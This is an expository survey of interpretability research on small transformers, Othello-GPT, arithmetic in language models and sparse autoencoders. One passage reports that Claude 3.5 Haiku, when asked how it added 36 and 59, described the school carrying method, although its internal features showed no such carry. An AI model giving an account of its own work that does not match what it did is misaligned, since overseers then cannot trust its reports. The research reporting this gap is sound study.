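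Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The single attention head gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it and copied the numbers in proportion to those weights, so the largest usually dominated the result.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers shortened the proof by showing that, for a network of this design, correct answers on certain sequences with at most three different numbers guarantee correct answers on all related sequences. To shorten it further, they replaced parts of the network with the simple patterns their explanation described, and assumed the worst case for whatever these patterns left out. They tried 102 strategies in all. The table's last column gives the number of quantities each proof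 leaves to be filled in by observation.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Computing steps | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million | about 16,000 |
| Simplified network, one of the best strategies | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |

The guarantee was also tighter for networks that matched the simple patterns more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. Its tightness therefore depends on the quality of the explanation as well as the amount of computation.

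The main obstacle was noise. A network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together, and each matrix is a simple pattern plus a small remainder in which the researchers could see no structure. A proof that uses only the four patterns has to allow for the worst possible combination of the four remainders. That allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the full matrices confirms that the remainders did not build up this way in the actual networks, but the proof was supposed to avoid that long calculation.

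Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, the obstacle is purely complexity, because there is no structure for a better concept to describe, and it can arise even in a model with one layer and one attention head. But it is hard to be sure, because Pizza scores would also look partly like noise to someone who knew only the Clock.

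Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. For each network, they built an idealised copy that followed their explanation exactly. If the copy scores the right answer above all others by a margin larger than the possible difference between the two networks' scores, the real network must also give the right answer. Because the copy treats all inputs alike, running it once gives this margin for every input. Wu and colleagues also built a similar proof from the coset account.

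The coset proof guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network. The proof based on the new account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of them, in a third of the time it took to check every input, and 0% for most of the rest. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their account. Some lacked units for certain pairs of corners. Yet all 100 had the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's groups had each described. The researchers discovered that they did not understand these networks only when they could not write the proofs.

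An explanation can be true and still yield a guarantee of 0%. The coset account describes something real, but it got this result because a proof has to cover the worst case for every detail the account leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their pessimistic assumptions may have been unnecessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together. Compact proofs are less useful for judging whether anyone has learned something, and Gross and colleagues concede that theirs produced no important new insight into the networks.

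### How many explanations should one network have?

The Clock and the Pizza belonged to different networks, but conflicting explanations can also fit the same network, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR. Besides interpreting circuits, they started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks whether only the first is on or only the second. Each has its own intermediate results. To test an algorithm, a researcher looks for units that seem to hold one of these results, sets them to the values they would have on a different input, and sees whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three units, and both passed this test perfectly, each in several different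 places in the network.

Williams and colleagues would expect to find different explanations for different purposes. But Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, and looked for explanations that contradict each other. They discuss two possible responses without insisting on either. Researchers could adopt stricter criteria, or they could stop expecting a single explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network.

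Sometimes a more abstract description removes the disagreement. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one general strategy, much as different machine code can implement the same program. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split one problem into several smaller ones. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, we can add them modulo 3, which gives 1, and modulo 4, which also gives 1. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 1, so the answer is 1.

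Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the number that all the cosets share. A prime such as 113 cannot be split exactly, so the network uses approximate cosets, which are the sets of numbers that make a given hidden unit positive. Several overlapping sets are enough to single out the answer. According to the paper, this description fits every architecture it covers.

This helps anyone who wants to know what such networks have in common. But the abstract strategy leaves out the midpoints, so it does not explain why a Pizza network has trouble with numbers that are nearly opposite each other. Predicting the network's mistakes still requires the more detailed account.

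### A network of 432 numbers

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that had also funded Gross and colleagues' work, released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks, as a challenge for researchers to explain. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. In the family ARC has studied longest, each network takes in a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second largest.

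The smallest example that ARC describes has ten weights and takes two numbers as input, so the second largest is the smaller one. In a tidied version that ARC built by hand, two hidden units process x₁ and then x₂, and their final values are max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The score for the first position is the first value minus the second, which equals x₂ − x₁. The score for the second position is x₁ − x₂, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

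The trained version is slightly less regular. ARC divided the network's possible inputs into six regions and proved that its answers are right throughout four of them. In the other two, a pair of coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

That calculation illustrates what ARC means by an explanation, which is an estimate of how well a network performs, derived from its weights without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by using the same amount of computation to test the network on random examples. The estimate for a network with 32 weights more or less meets this demanding standard, but the number of regions grows so fast with the length of the list that ARC also had to look for approximate symmetries.

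ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the network's 16 hidden units do. Two keep track of the largest number so far, and three compute the largest number with one position left out. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the remaining 11 units in the trained network are densely connected to one another, and ARC could not match them to parts of the hand-built version. ARC would consider even an estimate as good as random sampling a major research breakthrough.

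The transformer that adds modulo 113 has about 500 times as many weights, yet researchers can explain it much better. The comparison is not quite fair, because the circular method alone does not give an estimate of accuracy. However, Wu and colleagues report that later researchers worked out how hidden units perform the multiplication in modular addition, and used this to calculate limits on a network's error. The larger network was easier to explain because it is regular and because mathematicians already had the right concept.

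Size alone therefore cannot explain these failures. In the dispute over shuffles, both groups of researchers could run the network on all 14,400 possible inputs, and more data of the same kind would still have fit both accounts. A new concept resolved the dispute for about half the networks, so the obstacle in those cases was conceptual, if obstacles are classified by what removes them.

A small network can still be complex. Stander and colleagues remark that even theirs is too large to visualise all at once, and a network with 16 units can be as hard to survey as Sluga's soccer match. ARC blames "philosophical confusion" about the meaning of explanation for the field's neglect of such small networks. A concept like the tetrahedron may yet make sense of the 11 unexplained units, but 432 numbers may already be close to the shortest accurate description of what that network does.

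## One rule or many: a model of Othello and language models that add

Researchers can run the small networks that add modulo 113 on every possible input, but they can't do this with Othello-GPT, which has 25 million weights. Still, the rules of Othello, the board game it learned, fit into a few sentences, so researchers have something definite to look for inside the model. The same is true of language models that add two numbers, since children learn a method for this in school. In both cases researchers hoped to find a general procedure, but several found a long list of special rules instead.

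### A network that never saw the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which hold discs from the start. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves, with one symbol for each of the 60 playable squares, and the network was trained to predict the next symbol. It was not given the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares are neighbours. On new games its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't account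 for this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. For each label, a linear probe multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds up the results, then picks the label with the highest total. Every linear probe got more than 20% of squares wrong, a poor result given that linear probes on an untrained network got only about 27% wrong. A nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer of its own, got fewer than 2% wrong. On the untrained network it did hardly better than a linear probe, so the hidden layer alone does not explain its accuracy on the trained one.

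To check that the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, and then let the network finish its computation. If the altered position allowed ten legal moves, they took the network's ten highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they changed nothing. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

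### Whose disc is it?

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear representation in the same network by changing the probes' labels. The new probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

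| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The XOR problem explains why the labels matter. Suppose one activation, *m*, is 1 when a disc is mine and 0 when it is yours, and another, *t*, is 1 when White is about to move and 0 when Black is.

| About to move | *t* | Disc is | *m* | Colour |
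|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | mine | 1 | black |
| Black | 0 | yours | 0 | white |
| White | 1 | mine | 1 | white |
| White | 1 | yours | 0 | black |

The disc is black exactly when *m* and *t* differ. This is XOR, so a probe for "black" needs a hidden layer, while a linear probe for "mine" only has to read *m*. The hidden layer in Li and colleagues' probe was converting the network's "mine" encoding into the researchers' "black" label.

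The network's terms, "mine" and "yours", suit the game better than "black" and "white". The rule "a legal move traps your discs between two of mine" covers both players, but the same rule in black and white needs two versions. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. They admitted that "mine" and "yours" seem sensible in hindsight, and took this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

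Conceptual confusion only partly explains this case. Changing the labels solved the problem with the same data and the same kind of probe, but Li and colleagues had already solved it with a more flexible probe, which let them control the network almost as well. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues.

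The new labels helped more with tracing the computation. Because the residual stream is a running total, researchers can split a linear probe's reading into a contribution from each part of the network, which they can't do with a nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues used this to show how the network identifies empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer pass along which squares the players have already used. A probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy just before those heads act and 98.9% just after.

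They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this became more common as the game went on. A network that uses the board to choose moves should get the board right first. Late in a game, most of the board is full and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder method may be good enough. Changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves at this stage, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding them.

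### Hundreds of small rules

None of this explains how the network works out who owns each disc. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), a report on work in progress, uses one neuron in an early layer as its main example. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, this neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". That is usually right, because a move to A4 often captures the discs beside it, and it is now the opponent's turn. But the neuron doesn't distinguish whose discs are on the occupied squares, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct its errors. It also works only in that one place, so the same pattern two rows down needs other neurons.

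The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in the later layers that detected the pattern almost without error, usually along with other patterns that allow the same move. Their best guess was that the network has a large collection of independent rules of thumb rather than a compact algorithm, though they couldn't rule out that it has both.

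Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, one of the layers most involved in choosing moves, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons.

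A narrower test gave weaker results. Singh and colleagues chose a pattern that makes a certain move legal and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to it. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the positions where the pattern was present, compared with 7.9% of those where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons identified using the trees were therefore relevant. But in about two thirds of the positions with the chosen pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, and they infer that other mechanisms contribute.

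Their trees also leave more than half of the neurons in the layer unexplained. Some of these neurons may follow rules with five or more conditions, which would need a bigger tree. Others may function only in groups, in which case the single neuron is the wrong unit to study and bigger trees would not help.

### What counts as a world model

Li and colleagues asked whether language models only learn surface statistics or build a "world model", an understandable model of the process that produced their data. Later researchers have mostly favoured the world-model view. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models also learned very similar features of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses when such systems can be said to understand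 something, and uses Othello-GPT as an example of a system that learns a hidden model of both the board and the rules.

The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is stronger than the evidence that it understands the rules. The network keeps a record of the position, seemingly only one, and its predictions depend on it. When Singh and colleagues deleted the directions that their linear probe used and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe did no better than guessing among the three labels. But someone who understood the rules would not need to learn separately what happens at A4 and what happens two rows down. Whether Othello-GPT has a world model therefore depends partly on whether "world model" means an accurate record of the current position or a general grasp of how positions change, and more probing can't settle which meaning to use.

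### A map that fits anything

Li and colleagues recovered the board from the network's activations using a probe with only a small hidden layer. With a much more flexible mapping, researchers can find almost anything in a network, whether or not it is there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this for a leading method of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

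The method is a more flexible form of the test that Méloux and colleagues used on XOR. Suppose a language model has to complete "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to". One algorithm decides whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network does this, researchers train a map that translates the activations of one layer into new coordinates, some of which are reserved for the algorithm's intermediate result. They replace the values in those coordinates with values from another sentence, translate everything back into activations and let the network finish. If the giver in that other sentence was named first, the answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben". The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

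Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then for any algorithm and any network that both solve the task, some map gives a perfect score. The proof makes a few further assumptions, most importantly that different inputs never produce identical activations in a layer and that the layer can be set to produce any possible answer. They argue that both hold well enough in practice.

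If every input produces its own distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can use them to identify the input and then supply whatever answer the algorithm requires. In that case, the algorithm is in the map and not in the network. The map works like the catalogue of a library that shelves its books in random order. A book's shelf number has nothing to do with its subject, but anyone with the catalogue can go from one to the other.

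Flexible maps also did this in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried sentences like the one about Anna and Ben on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm scored 100% on untrained models with random weights. It also matched the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned to complete the sentences correctly.

One answer is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but cannot store a catalogue. For the largest of these models, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end, as the score on a believable test should. But there is good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma and admit that they cannot formally justify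 their inclination towards linear maps.

Another weakness of the linear restriction is that it is safe only for someone who already has the right concepts. In Othello-GPT, linear probes with the labels "black" and "white" wrongly suggested that the network had no clear record of the board. Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics. The force of gravity between two objects depends on the square of the distance between them, so a network that computed this force might well have a neuron for the squared distance. Someone looking for the distance itself would call that representation nonlinear, even though it is linear in the squared distance.

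Testing the map on new cases is probably a better safeguard, because a map that has only memorized its training cases won't work on others. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with another set. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe passed a comparable test, since they could use it to steer the network even in positions that cannot arise in a legal game.

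### Three accounts of a simple sum

Language models can complete "36+59=" with "95" in a single step. Three groups of researchers have looked inside models to see how they do this, and their conclusions seem incompatible.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama model, which has eight billion weights, they found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where the multilayer perceptrons then produce the answer. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance on problems that the model solves correctly.

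They then took the 200 most influential neurons in each of the last 16 layers and plotted how each one responded to different pairs of numbers. Many of the plots had obvious patterns. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. For each of the four operations, Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the neurons to such types. Each type only slightly raises the score of the right answer, but together they are usually enough to produce it. Disabling all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

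Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B as well, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and found something much tidier. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three seemed to represent a number *a* by nine quantities, which are *a* itself and the following pair for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100:

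cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

With only one period, these quantities would trace a helix, because counting upwards moves the point round a circle and along a line at the same time. To test the idea, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activations for its first number with those their formula gives for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The formula's activations raised it by 7.21, the model's real activations for the new number by 8.34, and a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size by 6.13.

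They also found that, by the end of the prompt, GPT-J's activations closely fit a helix for the sum *a* + *b*, and the other two models gave similar results. They took this as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock, a method by which some small networks add on a circle. It is good evidence that the models compute positions on circles, but weaker evidence for the Clock in particular. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks also place numbers on circles and extract their sum, but by a different calculation. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

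In the third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement for it out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which ones influenced the answer to 36 + 59. They found two parallel pathways that together give 95. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other handled the last digit, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5".

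The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was useful in a wider range of contexts than a memorised answer to one sum would be. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so adding a volume number that ends in 6 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

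This account is the most vivid of the three but covers the least. Each trace describes a single prompt, and the replacement model only approximates the real one. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the successful cases to write about.

### How far the accounts agree

The three accounts are more alike than their titles suggest. The helix's circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit of the answer: 36 is at 6, 59 is at 9, and their sum is at 5. The straight part of the helix and the circle with a period of 100 give the answer's rough size. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two kinds of information in Claude. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe also supply both, because some respond to a range of values and others to a remainder.

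The same neuron might fit two of the accounts. If a neuron takes its input from the circle with a period of 10 and becomes active only near one point, a researcher who plots its activity will see a heuristic for sums ending in a particular digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that they could model the inputs to individual neurons in GPT-J with helices. So it is quite possible that the heuristics are what the circular method looks like when researchers examine one neuron at a time.

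Nikankin and colleagues had considered an earlier proposal of this kind and thought it was only a partial explanation. The helix is a shorter description than theirs, but it covers less. Their case is stronger for arithmetic in general than for addition. They studied four operations, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for the others.

Neither description explains mistakes very well. Both groups restricted their main interventions to problems that the model gets right, which makes sense for finding out how it succeeds. But GPT-J gets about one sum in five wrong, and a network that carried out the Clock precisely would get none wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones in the smaller Llama 3 model. They expected too few heuristics to apply to the problems it got wrong, but slightly more applied to those than to the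 problems it got right. The neurons gave the correct answer less support when the model was wrong. That explains the errors in general terms, but it doesn't predict which sums the model will get wrong.

### Was it a mistake to look for an algorithm?

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The same features were active as before, and none of them carried a 1. Claude had learned to explain addition from texts people wrote, separately from learning to do it.

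If "the algorithm" means a procedure that a person could follow one step at a time, then looking for it was a mistake. A person keeps track of an Othello game by updating the board after every move, which can take 60 steps in a row. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it can perform only eight steps in a row, though each step can involve thousands of operations at once. It also can't start from the finished board it worked out for the previous move, because that board is complete only in the later layers, and the early layers, which begin the work on the next move, have no access to them. The network must therefore do most of its work in parallel.

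Even carefully designed parallel computation tends to look like a heap of unrelated rules. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' report pointed out that a fast adding circuit consists of many simple logical operations, none of which resembles an algorithm for addition. An ordinary program for finding legal moves in Othello also makes a long series of local checks, and if a machine made them all at once, an observer without the source code might see no system in them. The commenter suggested asking instead, as circuit theory does, whether a short description can generate the whole list of rules, in which case the list is one algorithm with its steps laid out side by side.

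This version of the demand seems right, and researchers have partly met it. Nine quantities describe much of how GPT-J represents the numbers it adds. For Othello, the rule of the game generates all 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a single template covers a large set of rules for flipping discs, each specifying a direction, a number of discs to flip and the square at the far end of the line.

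It is less clear how closely the network's own neurons follow a template. Othello-GPT started with no information about which squares are neighbours, so it had to learn the rule separately for each part of the board, and there is no reason to expect the copies to be identical. Singh and colleagues fitted a separate tree to every neuron, so their results do not show whether one template would have been enough. If the copies differ from the template in arbitrary ways, no better concept will shorten the list of differences, and the complexity diagnosis is correct.

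How much those differences matter depends on what someone wants to explain. The template may be enough to explain how a network that never saw a board can play legal moves. But it cannot explain the one move in 10,000 that is illegal, because a program that followed the template exactly would never make it.

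## Dictionaries of features in language models

Some neurons in Othello-GPT may make sense only as part of a group, and single neurons are often poor units of analysis in language models too. Barez and colleagues would accept that a neuron stands for "blue" if it is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if changing it shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead "polysemantic", meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things.

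No operation singles out individual numbers in the residual stream, which is a further reason not to expect them to correspond to features. Inside a multilayer perceptron, by contrast, the cut-off at zero acts on each unit separately. An engineer could rotate all the activations in the residual stream, adjust the weights that read and write them, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A feature may therefore lie along any direction, meaning any fixed combination of the numbers.

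### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Its dimensions are the separate numbers in its activations. Take a layer with only two numbers and three properties of the input to represent, A, B and C. The network can give each property a direction in the plane, 120° from the other two:

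A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several properties are present, the network adds their directions together. A later part of the network reads a property by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that property's direction and adding the results.

| Present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
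| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With A alone, a cut-off at zero removes the two wrong readings. With A and B together, both readings fall to half strength, and with all three the directions cancel, so the layer looks the same as when none is present. The arrangement therefore works only if the properties seldom occur together. It also makes the individual numbers polysemantic, since the first responds to all three properties and the second to both B and C. Layers in real models have thousands of dimensions, so they can hold a great many directions that are almost at right angles and barely interfere with one another.

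Barez and colleagues warn that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can arise even in a network that has enough neurons for all its features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with a large dictionary, in which each entry has a direction *d*. For a given list of activations *x*, the autoencoder calculates how strongly each entry is active and adds up the directions in those proportions:

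fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Here *fᵢ* is the strength of entry *i*, and x̂ is the rewritten version of *x*. Training adjusts the directions, the weights *eᵢ* and the constants to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the error in the rewriting. The second is a penalty on using many entries, and a larger λ gives it more weight. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer versions have no penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

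The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the entries that reconstruct activations most sparsely are also the ones the model uses. The example in the plane shows how this can fail. To reconstruct "A and B" exactly with entries for A, B and C, the autoencoder needs two strengths of 1, which add 2λ to the loss. With a fourth entry at (0.5, 0.87), it needs only one, which adds λ. The fourth entry lowers the loss even though the example has only three properties by construction.

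Since a dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, researchers usually have a language model describe them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) follows a procedure in which one model reads up to 15 passages on which an entry is most active and writes a short description. A second model, given only the description, predicts which of 100 other passages activate the entry. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.

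### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries tend to split entries that smaller ones keep whole. An entry for mathematics may become separate entries for algebra, geometry and so on. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one entry for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a small l in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They see little harm in this, since both entries are easy to recognise and either level of detail may be useful.

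Chanin and colleagues were more worried by an entry that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It scored 0.81 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, but it was inactive on "short", which the model could still spell. A different entry, for the word "short", had a small component in the "starts with S" direction. That component was only about a fifth as large as the main entry's, but the "short" entry was about five times as active on this word as the main entry normally was on others, so it supplied about as much first-letter information. Switching off the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

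Absorption occurs when a sparse autoencoder folds one feature into the entry for another. It follows from the loss, which favors using few entries. The word "short" always begins with S, so an autoencoder with separate entries for "short" and "begins with S" has to use both whenever the word appears. If the entry for "short" also encodes the first letter, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations equally well with that entry alone.

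Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, the entry for the more general feature did not activate if the more specific one was present. The cause was the assumption that the most economical description is the right one, rather than crowding or size, since the example had no superposition and only four features. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model dictionaries they tested, and changing the size or the penalty did not eliminate it.

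An entry can look reliable but miss some cases, which is dangerous in practice. Someone who relied on an entry for deception to detect it would have no warning that the entry failed to activate on a particular kind of deception that had its own entry.

### The search for canonical units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough dictionary converges on the model's true features. It calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

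To test whether the dictionaries were complete, they trained eight on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the error falls, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If it rises, the smaller dictionary probably had that information already and now contains it twice. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding entries of this kind tended to reduce the error. So the smaller dictionaries lacked some of the larger ones' entries and had coarser versions of others.

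Some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller entries at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each of three colours and three shapes, needs two entries to describe each object, such as "blue" and "square". If the dictionary instead has nine entries, one for each combination, it needs only one per object, such as "blue square". The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, just as it favoured the fourth entry in the plane.

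They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, to see whether those directions were themselves sums of simpler ones. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four to represent each direction. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

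These results are strong evidence against the idea that training ever larger dictionaries will reveal the model's basic units, but weaker evidence about which units the model uses in its computation. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and being able to write a direction as a sum does not show that any part of the model processes the terms separately. As with Wittgenstein's broom, the description in terms of parts need not be the more fundamental one. To find out whether GPT-2 computes with "Einstein" or with "scientist" and "German", researchers would have to intervene on each and see which later parts of the model change.

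The dictionaries are also not unique. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) cites earlier findings that the same kind of autoencoder, trained on the same data from a different random start, can produce a very different dictionary.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested. A scan covers many small regions, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 regions will produce about 50.

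*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the study of neural networks has the same problem in a worse form. Its simplest example is a BERT language model with random weights and no training. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The usual statistical correction would probably remove the correlations, but it does not help when an effect is real and has nothing to do with what the network learned. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can use words such as "wonderful" that suggest a favourable review. A score well above chance may therefore be no better than the same method would get from an untrained network, and the only way to find out is to run the method on one.

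Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoders. They trained dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomised weights. As a control, they fed a trained model random numbers in place of its representation of each word. For each dictionary, they had a language model describe 100 entries and tested how accurate the descriptions were. In the largest model, descriptions of entries from the random copies were about as accurate as those from the trained model, while descriptions from the control were close to chance. Training made more of a difference in the smallest models.

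The entries differed, however. Heap and colleagues measured whether each entry was active on one word or many. Entries became less tied to particular words in later layers of the trained models, but not in the random copies, where most were little more than detectors for one or a few words. The usual test measures whether someone can describe an entry, and a dictionary full of word detectors scores well because a description such as "active on the word *river*" is accurate and easy to test.

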